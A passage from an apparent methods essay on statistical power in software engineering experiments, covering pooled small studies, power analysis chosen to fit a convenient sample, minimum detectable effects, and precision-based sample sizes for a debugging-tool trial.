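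Small studies can be worthwhile if researchers plan to pool them, as in a family of experiments. Combining four small experiments gives about the same power as one large experiment with the same total sample, provided that the team reports every result and the experiments are similar enough to combine. If reviewers reject small studies only when they find no effect, the pooled estimate will be inflated, because the remaining studies exaggerate the effect. Rejecting every study below a certain size would avoid that bias but throw away usable data.

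Professional developers are hard to recruit, but crossover designs and repeated tasks allow researchers to get more information from each one, as in METR's first trial. However, this makes conclusions about other developers less certain. If even an efficient design cannot detect the smallest effect of interest, researchers can still publish the data for a later meta-analysis, without claiming to have answered the question.

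#### Power analysis as a ritual

Requiring a power analysis could lead many teams to assume whatever effect size fits the sample they can recruit. A team that can recruit only 34 people, for example, can assume an effect of d = 1, correctly calculate that it needs 17 per group, and report 80% power. The study in which templates recommended power analysis but sample sizes did not increase suggests that this worry is realistic.

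Reviewers can make this harder by asking why a smaller effect would not matter. A team could also report the minimum detectable effect for the sample it can get, so readers can judge whether that effect is small enough. The team with 34 people would report that its experiment reaches 80% power only for effects of about one standard deviation or more.

#### Abandoning significance tests

Some statisticians think that researchers should stop using significance tests because the 5% threshold is arbitrary and encourages selective reporting. Power is the probability of a significant result, so it would then lose its formal role. But small studies would still exaggerate effects if journals published only those whose Bayesian or confidence intervals excluded zero.

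Researchers who reject significance tests can plan for precision instead, by choosing a sample size that makes the interval narrow enough for a decision. To estimate the debugging tool's saving to within 5 minutes either way, a two-group experiment needs about 123 developers per group. That is nearly twice the 64 needed for 80% power to detect a 10-minute saving, so small experiments are still insufficient without significance tests.
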